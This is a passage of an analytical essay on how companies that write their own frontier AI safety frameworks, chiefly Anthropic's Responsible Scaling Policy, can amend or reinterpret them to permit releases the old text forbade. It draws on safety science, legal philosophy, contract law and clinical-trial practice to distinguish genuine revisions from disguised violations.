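# Amending AI safety frameworks instead of violating them

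## Safety frameworks, violations and the power to amend

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out the protective measures required for each dangerous ability a model might have. It also specifies who in the company decides whether those measures are enough. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Both deal with extreme harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and with AI systems that speed up AI research.

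In September 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then named ARC Evals, proposed what it called responsible scaling policies. Its proposal already included a sample escape clause. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the laws that build on these frameworks include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But each company wrote its own framework and kept the power to rewrite it.

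That power creates a puzzle. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Suppose a company has made that promise, has finished a model that falls under it, and does not have the measures ready. It can release the model anyway, in which case its employees and the press can point to a broken promise. Or its board can adopt a new text that permits the release, and the company can ship the model the next morning. The public gets the same model with the same safeguards either way. Only the first course counts as a violation. (Anthropic did take this promise out of its policy, by amendment, in February 2026.)

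### Errors and violations

The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors from violations in *Human Error* (1990), a study of how people contribute to accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and other hazardous systems. Safety researchers still use the distinction. Reason defined an error as a planned action that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. An operator who means to close one valve but closes the one next to it has made an error, and so has one who carries out a bad plan perfectly. A violation is a deliberate departure from practices "deemed necessary (by designers, managers and regulatory agencies)" to keep a hazardous system safe. Reason added that a violation is not always reprehensible, since people sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule.

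Reason named two main kinds of violation. Routine violations are habits of cutting corners, which grow where the easy way is quicker and nobody punishes people for taking it. Exceptional violations are one-off departures from the rules that people make in unusual circumstances, as the operators at Chernobyl did during the test that destroyed the reactor. He treated unintended violations, where someone breaks a rule without meaning to, and sabotage, where someone breaks it to do damage, as border cases.

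Reason defines violations as departures from practices deemed necessary by designers, managers and regulators, who are normally different people with different interests. In nuclear power, for example, one firm designs the reactor, another runs it, and the agency that licenses it doesn't profit from the electricity. When an operator bypasses an interlock, somebody else deemed the interlock necessary and still does. A company that writes its own AI safety framework fills all three roles. It designs the model, manages the people who train and sell it, and decides which practices are necessary. If it stops deeming a practice necessary, a later departure from that practice is not a violation under Reason's definition.

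Reason also held that one can describe an error in terms of a single person's thinking, whereas a violation exists only in relation to social rules and procedures. A company that amends its rules can therefore permit a release that was previously forbidden, but the amendment does not correct a botched evaluation.

Violations are still possible. An engineer who switches off a required filter has violated the framework, because the engineer can't amend it. The company can also violate its framework by acting first and amending later or never. But it can't easily be forced into a violation, because those who control the text can amend it to permit the act at any point beforehand.

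A small and fairly innocent example comes from Anthropic's first year under its policy. When it adopted version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic reported on its policy updates page that it had fallen short of the full letter of version 1.0 in four ways (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. And in one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the "6x scaling buffer" that the policy required, a margin meant to keep a model from crossing a threshold unnoticed between tests.

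These cases fit Reason's categories only roughly. The missing techniques look like an error. The lateness is harder to classify, because Anthropic explained that the delay let its teams improve the tests. If they chose to run late for that reason, it was a violation, though hardly a reprehensible one. If they merely ran out of time, it was an error. The placeholder tasks raise a question of reinterpretation, because whether Anthropic broke any rule depends on which of two readings one accepts.

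Anthropic amended its framework in response to three of the four lapses. It extended the interval from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the fixed buffer with a request for informal estimates. Only in the case of the missing techniques did it change its practice to fit the rule, by tracking such gaps. Anthropic had respectable reasons for its responses. It judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and it argued that a three-month cycle rushed its testers and that nobody could yet estimate a buffer with confidence. Still, it could double its own deadline after missing it by three days because it set the rules it had to follow. An outside regulator would not usually respond that way to a firm that was three days late.

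### The parts of a framework

A framework has six parts: the capability thresholds, the safeguards, the evaluations, the decision-maker, the channel for reporting noncompliance and the procedure for amending the text. A company can in principle loosen its obligations through any of them.

A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers some further duty. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI applies these levels to three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The choice of categories matters as much as where the thresholds are set. In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so no degree of persuasive ability would by itself count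 as High or Critical. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its other policies.

Anthropic's thresholds are more elaborate, and the hardest to define precisely concerns automated research and development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) considers this threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended pace it has observed without such help. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

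In version 3.0, "double" could refer to either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, its progress amounts to a ninefold scale-up, and two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity is different and probably easier, since twice the research input need not yield twice the progress. Anthropic settled on the rate of progress in version 3.1 by publicly amending the text. If it had kept the old sentence and simply applied the reading it preferred, the change log would have had no record of the choice for anyone to examine.

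Safeguards are the measures that a threshold calls for. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model is Critical. Anthropic promises to keep or improve a set of existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls. Some of Anthropic's safeguards are precise enough to check, but other requirements, such as OpenAI's standard of sufficiency, leave nearly everything to the judgment of whoever applies them.

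Evaluations are used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer usually runs them. How much depends on them became clear in November 2026. In August, Anthropic had published a Risk Report, an assessment of its models that it now issues every three to six months, and it gave METR a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the automated-R&D threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zinner, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nonetheless leaned towards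 thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

Even a company acting in good faith has considerable control over when a requirement applies if the requirement depends on whether the company's own disputed estimate is 1.97 or 2. It has this control without amending the framework's text.

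The decision-maker is the person or body who decides whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, as of the April 2025 update, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the case and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on the deployment or development plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

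### Reporting noncompliance

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes the fifth part, the channel for reporting noncompliance, in some detail. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, take corrective action if the complaint proves correct, document its findings and protect the person who complained from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, proven or not. If a proven breach involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and "may" notify the public.

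In March 2026 Anthropic also published a revised reporting policy, which added channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

This is a serious mechanism and would probably catch an engineer who switches off a filter, but it is much less useful against an amendment. Staff report noncompliance with the current policy. An employee who believes the board changed a rule last week to allow this week's release has no noncompliance to report, unless somebody skipped a step in the amendment procedure. The employee can still object to the new rule in public, because Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, but nobody then has a duty to investigate.

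The Responsible Scaling Officer's role adds to this difficulty because one person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves deployment decisions under it and receives reports of violations. There are sensible reasons to combine these duties, since whoever applies a rule every day knows best where it fails. But it means that the same person can apply a requirement, reinterpret it and propose its repeal.

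About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is meant to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people proposed an amendment, that the board approved it and that the company published it on time, but would not need to assess whether the new rule was worse than the old one.

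Anthropic provides separately for outside experts to review its Risk Reports. These experts do address substance; METR, for example, disputed how close the company was to its threshold. The full process is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated-R&D threshold and the company has removed information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, though the Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewer's listed tasks are to address the quality of the report's information and reasoning, any disagreement with its key claims, and ways to reduce the risk further. They do not include judging whether the policy itself should have changed. A bold reviewer could still challenge an amendment, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, and reviewers may publish any concerns that don't reveal confidential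 material, including concerns about the company's conduct.

### Who may change the text

The governance section of Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, describes in a few lines how the policy can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

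The table compares this with the arrangements at two other developers. The OpenAI column is based on the company's April 2025 announcement, which summarizes the framework and does not describe a general procedure for amending it. The Microsoft column is based on the Frontier Governance Framework that Microsoft published in February 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Microsoft (February 2025) |
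|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Not specified; staff discuss possible improvements every six months |
| Who approves it | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not specified; leadership makes final decisions on safeguards | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it before adoption |
| When the public learns of it | On or before the effective date | Not specified in general; public acknowledgement if a competitor's release prompts the change | On adoption, "where appropriate" |
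| Whether the company must give reasons | No; it must record the differences | Only for a change prompted by a competitor | Not specified |
| Whether an outsider can refuse | No | No such power mentioned | No such power mentioned |

Anthropic's procedure is the most definite of the three, and the company has generally done more than the procedure requires. Most entries in its change log explain why the text changed, sometimes at length, and for several versions Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with the previous text. But it is not obliged to do either, and the log entry for version 3.0, the largest change so far, consists of two sentences and a link to a blog post.

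The procedure also requires no advance notice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic "can change the contents at any time" and concluded that the whole policy rests on trust. This slightly overstates the case, since a board has to meet and trustees have to be consulted, but a new text can take effect on the day the public first sees it. Anthropic has also used the procedure more often recently. The second version came thirteen months after the first, while five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

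The Trust is the nearest thing to an outside check, but on amendments the board only consults the trustees and makes the decision itself. The same document gives the trustees a veto over some other decisions. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because it adds little to the danger that other developers' systems already create (its "marginal risk"), both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the choice of external reviewers, a power it gained in version 3.2.

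The trustees can block a decision made under the policy but not a change to the policy itself. If they refused to approve a Risk Report, the rules would let the board consult them, overrule them and delete the requirement for their approval. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic has considered this. Directors might hesitate to defy a body that helps to choose them, but that restraint comes from corporate politics rather than the amendment procedure.

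One passage in version 3.4 does limit the grounds for a revision. Anthropic says that it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it is unable to achieve them. This is close to the rule one would want against disguised violations, but it applies to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document whose goals Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Version 3.4 places no similar restriction, even a soft one, on weakening the RSP itself.

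Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026. Writing on the 12th, Zinner treated its text as current and found nothing on Anthropic's policy page more recent than the August Risk Report. But by the end of that month, the company had taken on new restraints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, one of them is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Unless the company writes the wait into the RSP, it could also shorten or drop it without a board vote, notice to the trustees or an entry in the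 change log.

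## Whether a rule can bind an author who is free to repeal it

A company that releases a model its framework forbids, without amending the framework first, has committed a violation in the ordinary sense. An old argument in political philosophy implies that it has not, because the framework never bound the company in the first place. The argument has two premises:

1. Whoever can release himself from an obligation at will is not bound by it.
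2. The author of a safety framework can release itself from the framework at will.

The framework therefore does not bind its author. The company's engineers would still have to obey it, much as subjects have to obey a king's laws, but it would only describe what the company currently intends to do.

### Hobbes and Singer

Thomas Hobbes defended the first premise in *Of Civill Lawes*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, can make and repeal laws, and so can free himself whenever he likes by repealing the ones that trouble him. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign was free even before he repealed anything: "For he is free, that can be free when he will." He added that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because whoever can bind can also release.

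The American philosopher Marcus Singer gave the problem its modern form in 1959, in an article about private morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out his three premises. If one person owes another a duty, the other has a right against the first. Anyone with such a right can waive it, which releases the person who owed the duty. Nobody can release himself from an obligation. Someone with a duty to himself would have a right against himself. He could waive that right and so release himself, which the third premise rules out. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. He took "I owe it to myself" as a figure of speech, meaning roughly that I have every right to do something and would be foolish not to. On this view, a company that adopts a rule for itself owes itself no duty to follow it, and the rule is something like a New Year's resolution.

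### Bound until repeal

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Hobbes in 1996 that being able to get free is different from being free already. If a law covers the sovereign, it binds him until he repeals it. Cohen granted that a sovereign in this position can't complain about his lack of freedom.

Hobbes unintentionally supports Cohen when he holds, earlier in the same chapter, that only another law can repeal a law. This means that the old law stands until the new one exists. He could answer that the old law binds only the subjects. But then the sovereign is free because the law never covered him, and his power to repeal it is irrelevant to the argument.

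Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), tests Hobbes's principle with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, the principle becomes

◊◊p → ◊p

Muñoz offers a counterexample to the principle that if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is already permissible. A man is allowed to petition for an exemption from a law against baking birthday cakes, but he is not allowed to bake one until he has the exemption.

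A framework can have the same structure. Suppose that in situation 1 the framework forbids a release and the board has not amended it. In situation 2 the board has amended the framework to allow the release, but the company still holds the model back. In situation 3 the company has also released the model. The rules of situation 1 allow the board to amend the framework, so they permit situation 2, and the rules of situation 2 permit situation 3. Hobbes's principle implies that the rules of situation 1 permit the release too, but they forbid it. So the first premise is not a truth of logic, and a company that releases first and amends afterwards has broken a rule.

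A member of parliament who drives too fast has to pay the fine, even if she voted for the speed limit and could vote to repeal it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to the theory that laws are orders from a commander who stands outside them, because laws often apply to the people who make them. He thought legislating was more like promising, since legislators and promisors both use a power that existing rules give them and may be bound by the standard they create.

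Hart also described "rules of change," which specify who may alter the law and how. If these rules require a two-thirds majority to repeal a law, a vote by a bare majority doesn't repeal it. Hart called such a limit a disability rather than a duty, because the assembly has failed to make law but has not disobeyed anyone.

Rules of change give a reason to doubt the second premise, that the author can release itself *at will*. At Anthropic, for example, a change needs the board's approval. But a procedure only restrains people who don't control it. Hart distinguished two kinds of supreme legislature: one with continuing omnipotence, which can always repeal anything, including its own earlier limits on itself, and one with self-embracing omnipotence, which can use its power once to limit itself for good. He thought that both were coherent, and that what courts and officials accept determines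 which kind a country has. A company's board normally has the continuing kind of power over its framework. It could adopt a clause requiring a three-quarters vote and ninety days' delay, and later delete the clause by ordinary vote, unless a contract, the corporate charter or a statute prevented it.

Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) offers a way to judge how much a rule restrains its author in practice. Fuller listed eight conditions that a system of rules must at least roughly meet to count as law, three of which matter here. Constancy means the rules don't change so often that people can't plan by them. Prospectivity means a rule governs conduct after its adoption. Congruence means officials act as the declared rules require.

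Safety frameworks meet some of these conditions better than others. Anthropic's repeated revisions in 2026 make for a poor record on constancy, even though at least one only clarified an ambiguous sentence. An amendment that takes effect on the day of publication is formally prospective because it governs only later releases. But developers spend months training and testing a model, and by the time it is ready, staff and outside evaluators have planned around the old requirements. Fuller noted that sudden changes in the law do much the same harm as retroactive ones.

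Congruence matters most for reinterpretation. Hobbes warned that "the craft of an Interpreter" could give a law a meaning its author never intended, so that "the Interpreter becomes the Legislator". His remedy was to let only the sovereign appoint interpreters, which is useless if the sovereign is the one who needs restraining. A company that interprets its own framework can release itself from it without any vote, publication or delay. The second premise therefore remains partly true even under a demanding amendment procedure.

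### What reason a repealable rule gives

Even if a framework binds its author until repeal, it may still give the author no reason to do what it requires. Muñoz concedes this about duties a person can easily waive. If a sovereign bans littering, the ban gives him a reason not to litter while it is in force, but no reason not to repeal it and then litter.

Muñoz's concession rests on a principle he calls stability: a consideration can't be a reason against an act if it would lose its force once you did the act. When someone decides to harm themselves, the decision already includes their consent, so their duty not to disappears as they act against it. Muñoz compares this to promising to pick up a friend from the airport when the friend would gladly release you from the promise. You have a duty to the friend, but it gives you no reason to drive if you can be released with a phone call.

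A safety framework would achieve little if a company could comply just by amending it first. A company that wanted to ship a model would call a board meeting before the release, and the framework would give it no reason to hold the model back.

In *Binding Oneself*, Janis David Schaab argues that waivable duties give more reason to comply than this. He starts from the link between duty and blame. It makes little sense to blame someone for an act while granting that he had sufficient reason to do it, so nobody could be answerable for breaching a duty that gave no reason to comply. Schaab also thinks Muñoz misdescribes the ride from the airport, because the driver's duty lapses only if he phones first, not whenever he fails to turn up. The philosopher Paul Schofield had compared a person with a waivable duty to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that she is still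 restrained, though perhaps less than a detainee without keys.

More importantly, Schaab argues that releasing oneself from a duty is harder than it looks. On his account, I owe a duty to myself in a particular role, and only the concerns of that role can justify waiving it. If I owe it to myself as a philosopher to work on a paper, I can't waive the duty because I would like to play video games. Yuliya Kanygina, in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2022), adds that a release has no effect unless it is autonomous. Schaab reports her example of a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado. The student has not released himself from his duty to avoid self-harm, whereas a leading scientist who takes the same drug after careful thought has.

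Schaab's account suggests a test for amendments. If a company adopted a capability threshold to protect the public, evidence that the threshold was in the wrong place could justify removing it, but a wish to ship before a competitor could not. The test may suit companies better than individuals, because a company can assign the safety role and the commercial role to different people. But the test is only a moral one, so an amendment that a board makes for a bad reason still takes effect and governs the next release.

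The literature on duties to oneself also fits safety frameworks imperfectly, because it mostly concerns people who bear the harm themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates duties *to* oneself from duties *regarding* oneself. If you promise a friend to stop wearing tacky hats, the promise is about what you wear, but you owe it to the friend. A framework is about the developer's own conduct, but a biological weapon would kill other people. The developer can't consent to that risk for them by changing its rules. Whatever duty it had not to endanger them before it wrote the framework survives any amendment. By repealing a requirement, the developer removes only its own definite public statement of what that duty involves.

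### When a framework is a promise to other people

If a framework is a promise to others, the second premise of the sceptical argument is false, because only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. But publishing a document isn't enough to make a promise. The company has to commit to doing something, not just predict that it will or describe its plans. It also has to address the commitment to somebody and invite them to rely on it. "We will not deploy such a model until these safeguards are in place", said to governments that are deciding whether to legislate, comes close to a promise, while "We currently plan to wait" only describes a plan.

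A promise to the public is also hard to waive, because no one can speak for the whole public. In 1960 the philosopher Daniel Kading described a promise to do something after the recipient's death, which seems to bind even though nobody is left to waive it. A promise to the public would be almost as rigid. A developer that discovered its threshold rested on bad science would have no one to ask for a release, so a sensible developer would include a power to revise in the original promise.

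A notice that the framework is a "living document" might reserve such a power, or it might cancel the promise altogether. On the reading most favourable to the public, the company promises to keep the risk acceptable and reserves only the choice of means. It can then replace one safeguard with another that works as well, but it can't lower the level of protection. On a weaker reading, it promises to follow whatever text is in force and to announce changes, so a company that amends an hour before a release has kept its word. On the weakest reading, it has promised nothing and is only reporting its present practice. (People who disagreed about Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 disagreed partly about which reading was right.)

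The choice between these readings should depend on what the company led people to expect. If it announces a commitment in a headline and mentions its right to withdraw the commitment on the last page, it has encouraged people to rely on the commitment and then disclaimed responsibility if they do. At the least, it shouldn't get credit for making a promise while staying as free to change its plans as if it had only made a forecast.

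### Illusory promises in contract law

Judges have often dealt with promises that leave performance entirely up to the speaker, which contract law calls illusory. "I will sell you my car if I still feel like it" commits the seller to nothing, so it can't count as consideration, the thing of value that each side must normally give for a contract to be binding.

Many American cases concern employers who require their staff to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court, while keeping the right to change the arbitration rules. The Supreme Court of Texas enforced such an arrangement in *In re Halliburton Company* (2002). In November 1997, Halliburton told its employees that it was adopting an arbitration programme and that anyone who kept working after 1 January 1998 would be accepting it. James Myers, a welding foreman, stayed on. Halliburton later demoted him, and he sued for race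 and age discrimination. He argued, among other things, that Halliburton's own promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could change or end the programme.

The court disagreed because the programme's text contained two limits. An amendment could not apply to a dispute that Halliburton already knew about when it made the change. Termination would take effect only ten days after reasonable notice, and would not apply to disputes that had arisen earlier. Halliburton could therefore change its rules for future disputes, but could not use that power to avoid arbitrating one it already knew about.

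In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Incorporated* (2012), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law and ruled against the employer. John Carey, a former sales representative, had signed a form accepting the arbitration policy in the company's handbook. The same form gave the company the right to "revise, delete, and add to" the handbook, with changes communicated through official written notices. When Carey brought a class action for unpaid overtime, the company tried to send him to arbitration.

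The company argued that its form didn't expressly allow retroactive changes. The court replied that the form didn't forbid them either, and that courts had previously treated such silence as permission. The company also argued that it couldn't change the policy alone, because employees had to receive notice and accept the change by continuing to work. The court held that notice and acceptance were necessary but not sufficient. Even after giving ten days' notice, an employer might escape claims already in progress unless a provision protected them. The court therefore found the arbitration agreement illusory, and Carey could stay in court.

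The two holdings are consistent. Both employers kept a power to amend and provided for notice, but only Halliburton had exempted existing disputes from amendments, through what lawyers call a savings clause. Such a clause isn't always necessary. The law blog Disputing reported one exception in *Texas Supreme Court Holds Arbitration Agreement Does Not Require Savings Clause*, and the Fifth Circuit distinguished another case because the employer there had not expressly reserved a right to amend its arbitration agreement. The Fifth Circuit also noted that notice alone may be enough in Louisiana.

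*Carey* also discusses a Texas appeals case that resembles the "living document" problem. The employer, Weekley Homes, had written in its handbook that its policies were not "a promise by the Company" to handle any situation as the text described. It then tried to hold an employee to the handbook's arbitration policy. The Texas court refused to enforce that policy, even though the employee had agreed to the policies and the handbook provided for notice of changes.

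A developer could write a savings clause into its framework. For example, an amendment that loosens a requirement would take effect thirty days after publication and would not apply to any model whose training had begun before publication. The clause would also cover an amendment deleting it, so the deletion couldn't apply to those models either. Anthropic's procedure includes no such delay before amendments take effect.

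But the parallel is limited, because Halliburton's savings clause mattered only because a judge could apply it, and a board that ignored such a clause in a safety framework might never face a judge. When a court finds a promise illusory, it frees the other side, as it freed Carey from arbitration, but it doesn't make the promisor keep the promise. The public usually hasn't given a developer anything in exchange for its framework, so a court would usually have nothing to hand back. The nearest equivalent is political, since a government that held off legislating because of a framework can decide to legislate.

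### Ulysses and the announced rule

A developer might want to be bound. The social theorist Jon Elster studied this kind of wish in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them and dying, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. For Elster, binding oneself means doing something now that makes a later choice more likely by setting off a process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. Ulysses needs both the ropes and sailors who will disobey him. A company that writes its own framework resembles a Ulysses whose sailors will untie him when he asks, because it can repeal the framework whenever it wants.

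Elster later became more doubtful about applying the story to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that the people who write constitutions often aim to bind others rather than themselves.

Ulysses expects his desires to change. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a planner can have reason to abandon a plan even if nobody's aims change and nobody learns anything new. They called this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants people not to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect them. But if people build there anyway, the government's best choice will be to protect them, and people build because they foresee this.

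Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework in year one, announcing that it will not release models above some threshold until certain safeguards are ready. If staff, customers and governments believe the announcement, the developer gains recruits, trust and lighter regulation worth 10 units. In year two, it has such a model and the safeguards are late. It would lose 6 units in sales by waiting, or 2 units in reputation by dropping the rule.

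| What happens | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announcement believed, rule kept | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Announcement believed, rule dropped | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Announcement not believed, rule dropped | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In year one, announcing the rule and keeping it is worth 4 to the developer, while having no rule is worth 0. By year two, the developer has already received the 10, so it drops the rule, because keeping it would mean a loss of 6 and dropping it a loss of only 2. This can happen even if the developer was sincere in year one and has learned nothing new about the model's dangers. But if its audience can work this out in advance, nobody believes the announcement and the developer never gets the 10, so its freedom to amend the rule deprives it of the 4 it could have had.

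If the penalty for dropping the rule were 7 instead of 2, the developer would keep the rule, people would have reason to believe it would, and the developer would end up with 4 without incurring the penalty. A developer that expects to be tempted to drop its rule should therefore welcome a penalty that it can't remove.

The example leaves out the possibility that the rule is bad. Suppose the developer discovers during year two that the required safeguards don't work. With a penalty of 7 for any change, it would still wait, and would lose 6 for nothing. Penalizing only changes made without new evidence would avoid this loss, but someone other than the developer would have to judge the evidence.

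## How to tell a revision from a disguised violation

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has a framework with one rule, which is that it will not release a model above capability threshold T without safeguard S. A model is above T if it gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. S is a filter that would stop nine in ten of the misuse attempts that now succeed. OpenAI's rule for models with High capability has the same form. Larkfield has finished a model that is above T according to the company's own tests, and S won't be ready for another eight months.

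### Five options

Larkfield can comply with the rule by waiting for the filter. OpenAI describes a delay of this kind in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), saying it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Larkfield can also violate the rule by releasing the model anyway. It can invoke an escape clause, if its framework has one and the conditions hold. It can reinterpret the rule by deciding that "serious help" means more than its testers assumed, or that a weaker filter it already runs counts as S. Or its board can amend the rule.

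Larkfield has four alternatives to complying. They differ in some ways, but with any of them it can ship the same model in the same week with the same protections, and ten times as many attempts at misuse will succeed as would with S.

| Option | What the record shows | Who has to approve | What outsiders learn | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply and delay | Larkfield kept the rule | Nobody | Perhaps that the model is late | Lost sales |
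| Violate | A breach | Nobody has the authority | Perhaps nothing until somebody leaks it | Discipline, bad press, a fine if a law holds developers to their frameworks |
| Invoke an escape clause | Larkfield kept the rule and used an exception | Whoever the clause names | Whatever the clause obliges Larkfield to publish | None if the conditions hold |
| Reinterpret T or S | Larkfield kept the rule | Whoever reads the test results | Often only that the model passed | None, unless somebody works out the earlier reading |
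| Amend | Larkfield kept the new rule | The board | The new text, though perhaps not which model prompted it | Criticism |

One advantage of an open violation over an amendment is that the rule still stands, so Larkfield owes people an explanation and its next model faces the same requirement. An amendment removes that requirement for the next model and later ones.

### The definition

A disguised violation is an amendment or reinterpretation that a developer adopts to permit something the old rule forbade, without new evidence that the old rule was mistaken. Both the purpose and the lack of evidence are required. If Larkfield's board is desperate to release its model but has also learned that T was in the wrong place, the change is a correction, even though it is convenient. If the board carelessly loosens a rule with no release in mind, it has made a bad amendment but not a disguised violation.

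Evidence is new if Larkfield didn't have it when it adopted the rule. It also has to be about risk, such as evidence that models just above T don't help novices, or that S doesn't stop the people it was meant to stop. Delays to S and departing customers are no reason to think the model is safer than Larkfield believed.

Larkfield doesn't commit a disguised violation if it invokes an escape clause whose written conditions are met, because the old rule allowed the release. But it could commit one by stretching those conditions, which is a reinterpretation, or by adding the clause once it needs it, which is an amendment.

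Outsiders can't see a board's purpose, and the directors may not be sure of it themselves, so anyone applying this definition has to rely on indirect signs.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Before a clinical trial starts, the investigators are supposed to name a primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. If they can choose it after seeing the results, they can make a useless drug look good. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer that sets its threshold after seeing its model's score has an even easier task, since it can always put the threshold just above the score.

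ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline written for regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States, tells investigators to specify the design and main analysis before the trial begins. If they can't avoid a later change, they should explain it, document it and examine its effect.

The statistician Scott Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation of a Randomized Clinical Trial?*, proposed judging a change of endpoint by asking where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed the trial's own data on the outcome, and who is making the decision. He considered the last question the most important, and thought that the people who decide should know nothing about the results so far. A change that meets these conditions can be sound. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a commentary on the main guideline for reporting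 trials, describes a trial whose safety board saw in masked data that there were fewer deaths than expected, too few for the trial to give a clear answer at its planned size. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome that also counted hospital admissions.

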